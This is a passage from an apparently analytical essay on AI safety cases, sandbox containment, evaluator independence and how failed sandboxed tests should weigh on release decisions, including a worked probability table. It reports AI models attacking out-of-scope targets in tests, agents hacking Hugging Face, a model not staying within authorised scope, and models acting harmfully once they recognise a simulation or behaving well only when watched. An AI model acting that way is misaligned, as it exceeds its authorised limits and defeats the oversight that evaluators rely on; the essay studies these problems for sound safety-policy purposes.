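OpenAI presents these agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor could examine containment under the accord, but would need a reason to choose it over other topics.

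State bills mostly address who may do the checking. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for supporting several of them. California's SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency. Both had passed the legislature by early September and were on their way to the governor. As Lehane describes them, these two bills would make auditors more trustworthy but would not require them to examine sandboxes. Lehane also groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a possible basis for national rules. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires evidence of isolation.

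METR and Redwood's October search for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems is the closest thing to an outside check of containment, but it depended on OpenAI's permission. OpenAI had also chosen the one week that their earlier review covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A company that chooses the dates of a review can leave out the weeks when its staff missed the warnings.

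The small number of evaluators is another problem. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, investigated the July attack, searched OpenAI's systems and is now one of the company's embedded assessors. It has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Apollo has tested both companies' models. Even if METR's staff are entirely honest, they could still overlook the same kind of leak at both companies. Two clean findings from one evaluator are therefore weaker evidence than clean findings from two separate evaluators, just as sandbox layers that share a part protect less well than separate ones.

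An evaluator that depends on a few developers for access also has reason to avoid offending them, as METR and Redwood's admission about their wording in August suggests. SB 813 could increase the number of evaluators by recognising new organisations, or reduce it if only established ones qualify. In the meantime, M's developer could ask one firm to test M and another to check the sandbox, and say in the safety case whether the two share staff, tools or equipment.

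### Doubts about safety cases themselves

Some critics think the safety case format is part of the problem, because a developer starts out knowing the conclusion it wants, and a long structured document can make a weak conclusion look well supported. Feakins and colleagues discuss two objections from AI researchers. Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort how people think about the evidence, and that developers should concentrate on collecting it. Bowen and colleagues fear that a developer may stop testing once it has produced a single compelling case.

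Feakins and colleagues reply that the second objection misreads the standard, since military engineers keep reassessing equipment until it leaves service. They take Greenblatt's objection more seriously because safety engineers have long had the same worry, called "paper safety", that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this by writing the case after the model is finished. They also find gaps in published work, such as a cyber template that bases its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

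Their remedy is to begin with risk management. From the start of development, staff identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, control and monitor each hazard, and record what they did. The safety case then reports on work that has already shaped the system. Under this approach, staff would have listed M's package store as a hazard when they designed the sandbox, with a named control and a schedule for checking it. The change after run 60 would have conflicted with that entry, and someone might have noticed before the test ended.

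Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a model's life into separate cases, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's training guidelines are open to the same criticism. A leak during training can change how a model behaves in later tests, as OpenAI's experience suggests, and a case that covers only one stage can miss this effect. However, the proposal from Feakins and colleagues draws on industries whose products change more slowly than AI models, and staff can fill in a list of hazards mechanically, as they can any other form.

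Time pressure and automation make that more likely. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that developers increasingly use AI to write such documents, which can read well even if nobody at the company understands the argument. The paper proposes testing the person who makes the decision. They would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

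For M, a reviewer could ask the executive who approves the release which claims would no longer hold if the package store had been online. Another of the paper's tests is whether the simplifications in an argument are "true enough" for the decision. "The sandbox was isolated" is one such simplification, since no sandbox is perfect, and a leak too slow to affect a score might still matter for a claim that testing was safe. The paper applies the method to two scenarios, including one about an invented robotics company, and reports that it improved the analysis. The tests have not yet been tried on actual decision-makers.

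This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt's objection, because the developer still chooses the argument and pays for the document. But after the leak, M's developer needed to know which claims each run supported, and evidence collected without an argument would not have helped. A safety case is a practical way to record which claims each run supports.

### When a failed test should stop a release

Failing a sandboxed test can be a good reason to stop a release even when passing it would not have been a good reason to approve one. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its November post, OpenAI cites the model as one it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Even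 if the model had stayed within scope in every test, OpenAI would still have needed evidence about its safeguards, its monitoring and the situations the tests left out.

An invented example shows why the two results carry different weight. Evaluators put M in a simulation and count a failure if it attacks anything outside its task. A dangerous model would fail 60% of the time and an acceptable one 5%. If, as Kaur assumes, releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, release makes sense only when the chance that M is dangerous is below about 1%.

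The table gives that chance after each result. In the last two rows, there is a 50% chance that the sandbox was faulty, and a faulty sandbox makes any model fail 30% of the time.

| Sandbox | Chance that M is dangerous before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Sound | 10% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Possibly faulty | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Possibly faulty | 10% | 6.9% | 22% |

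If other evidence had already lowered the chance to 0.5%, a failed test would raise it above the limit and stop the release, even with a doubtful sandbox. If the chance was 10%, no single pass would lower it enough. The result depends on the assumption that a wrongful release is far worse than a delay. Someone who thought the two equally bad would release M after a pass in every row, and after a failure in three of the four rows.

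A failed test needs checking too. If a faulty sandbox made any model fail 60% of the time, the figure in the third row would be 0.9% instead of 1.3%, and the failure would no longer justify stopping the release. This could happen if operators told a model that every reachable computer was a target and then counted its attacks on those computers as misconduct. The developer should hold the release while it investigates, because it can still release the model later. It should not publicly attribute the failure to the model until it knows the cause.

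The UK's AISI avoided one of these problems when it tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one OpenAI held back. It simulated everything, including the systems that were off limits, so no outsider could be hurt, unlike in AISI's earlier tests with real internet access. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

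A failure on such a test matters even if the developer objects that the model knew it was in a simulation. Some newer Anthropic models took harmful actions in simulations only after correctly recognising them, but Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its surroundings were staged. A model that attacks whenever it believes nothing is real will do damage whenever it is mistaken. Doubt about what the model believed also weakens a pass, because a model may behave well only when it thinks evaluators are watching.

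AISI's result did not stop the release of Astra, which OpenAI had begun on 3 September, before the findings became public. OpenAI released the model with safeguards that AISI had switched off for its test, which can be reasonable if those safeguards work. But the case for release then rests heavily on them, and a reviewer should ask for evidence that they prevent this behaviour in particular.

Giving failures more weight also creates an incentive for developers to run fewer or easier tests if they expect a failed test to stop a release and a passed one to add little support for it. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting the list of tests before anyone has results and treating a missing test as a failed one.
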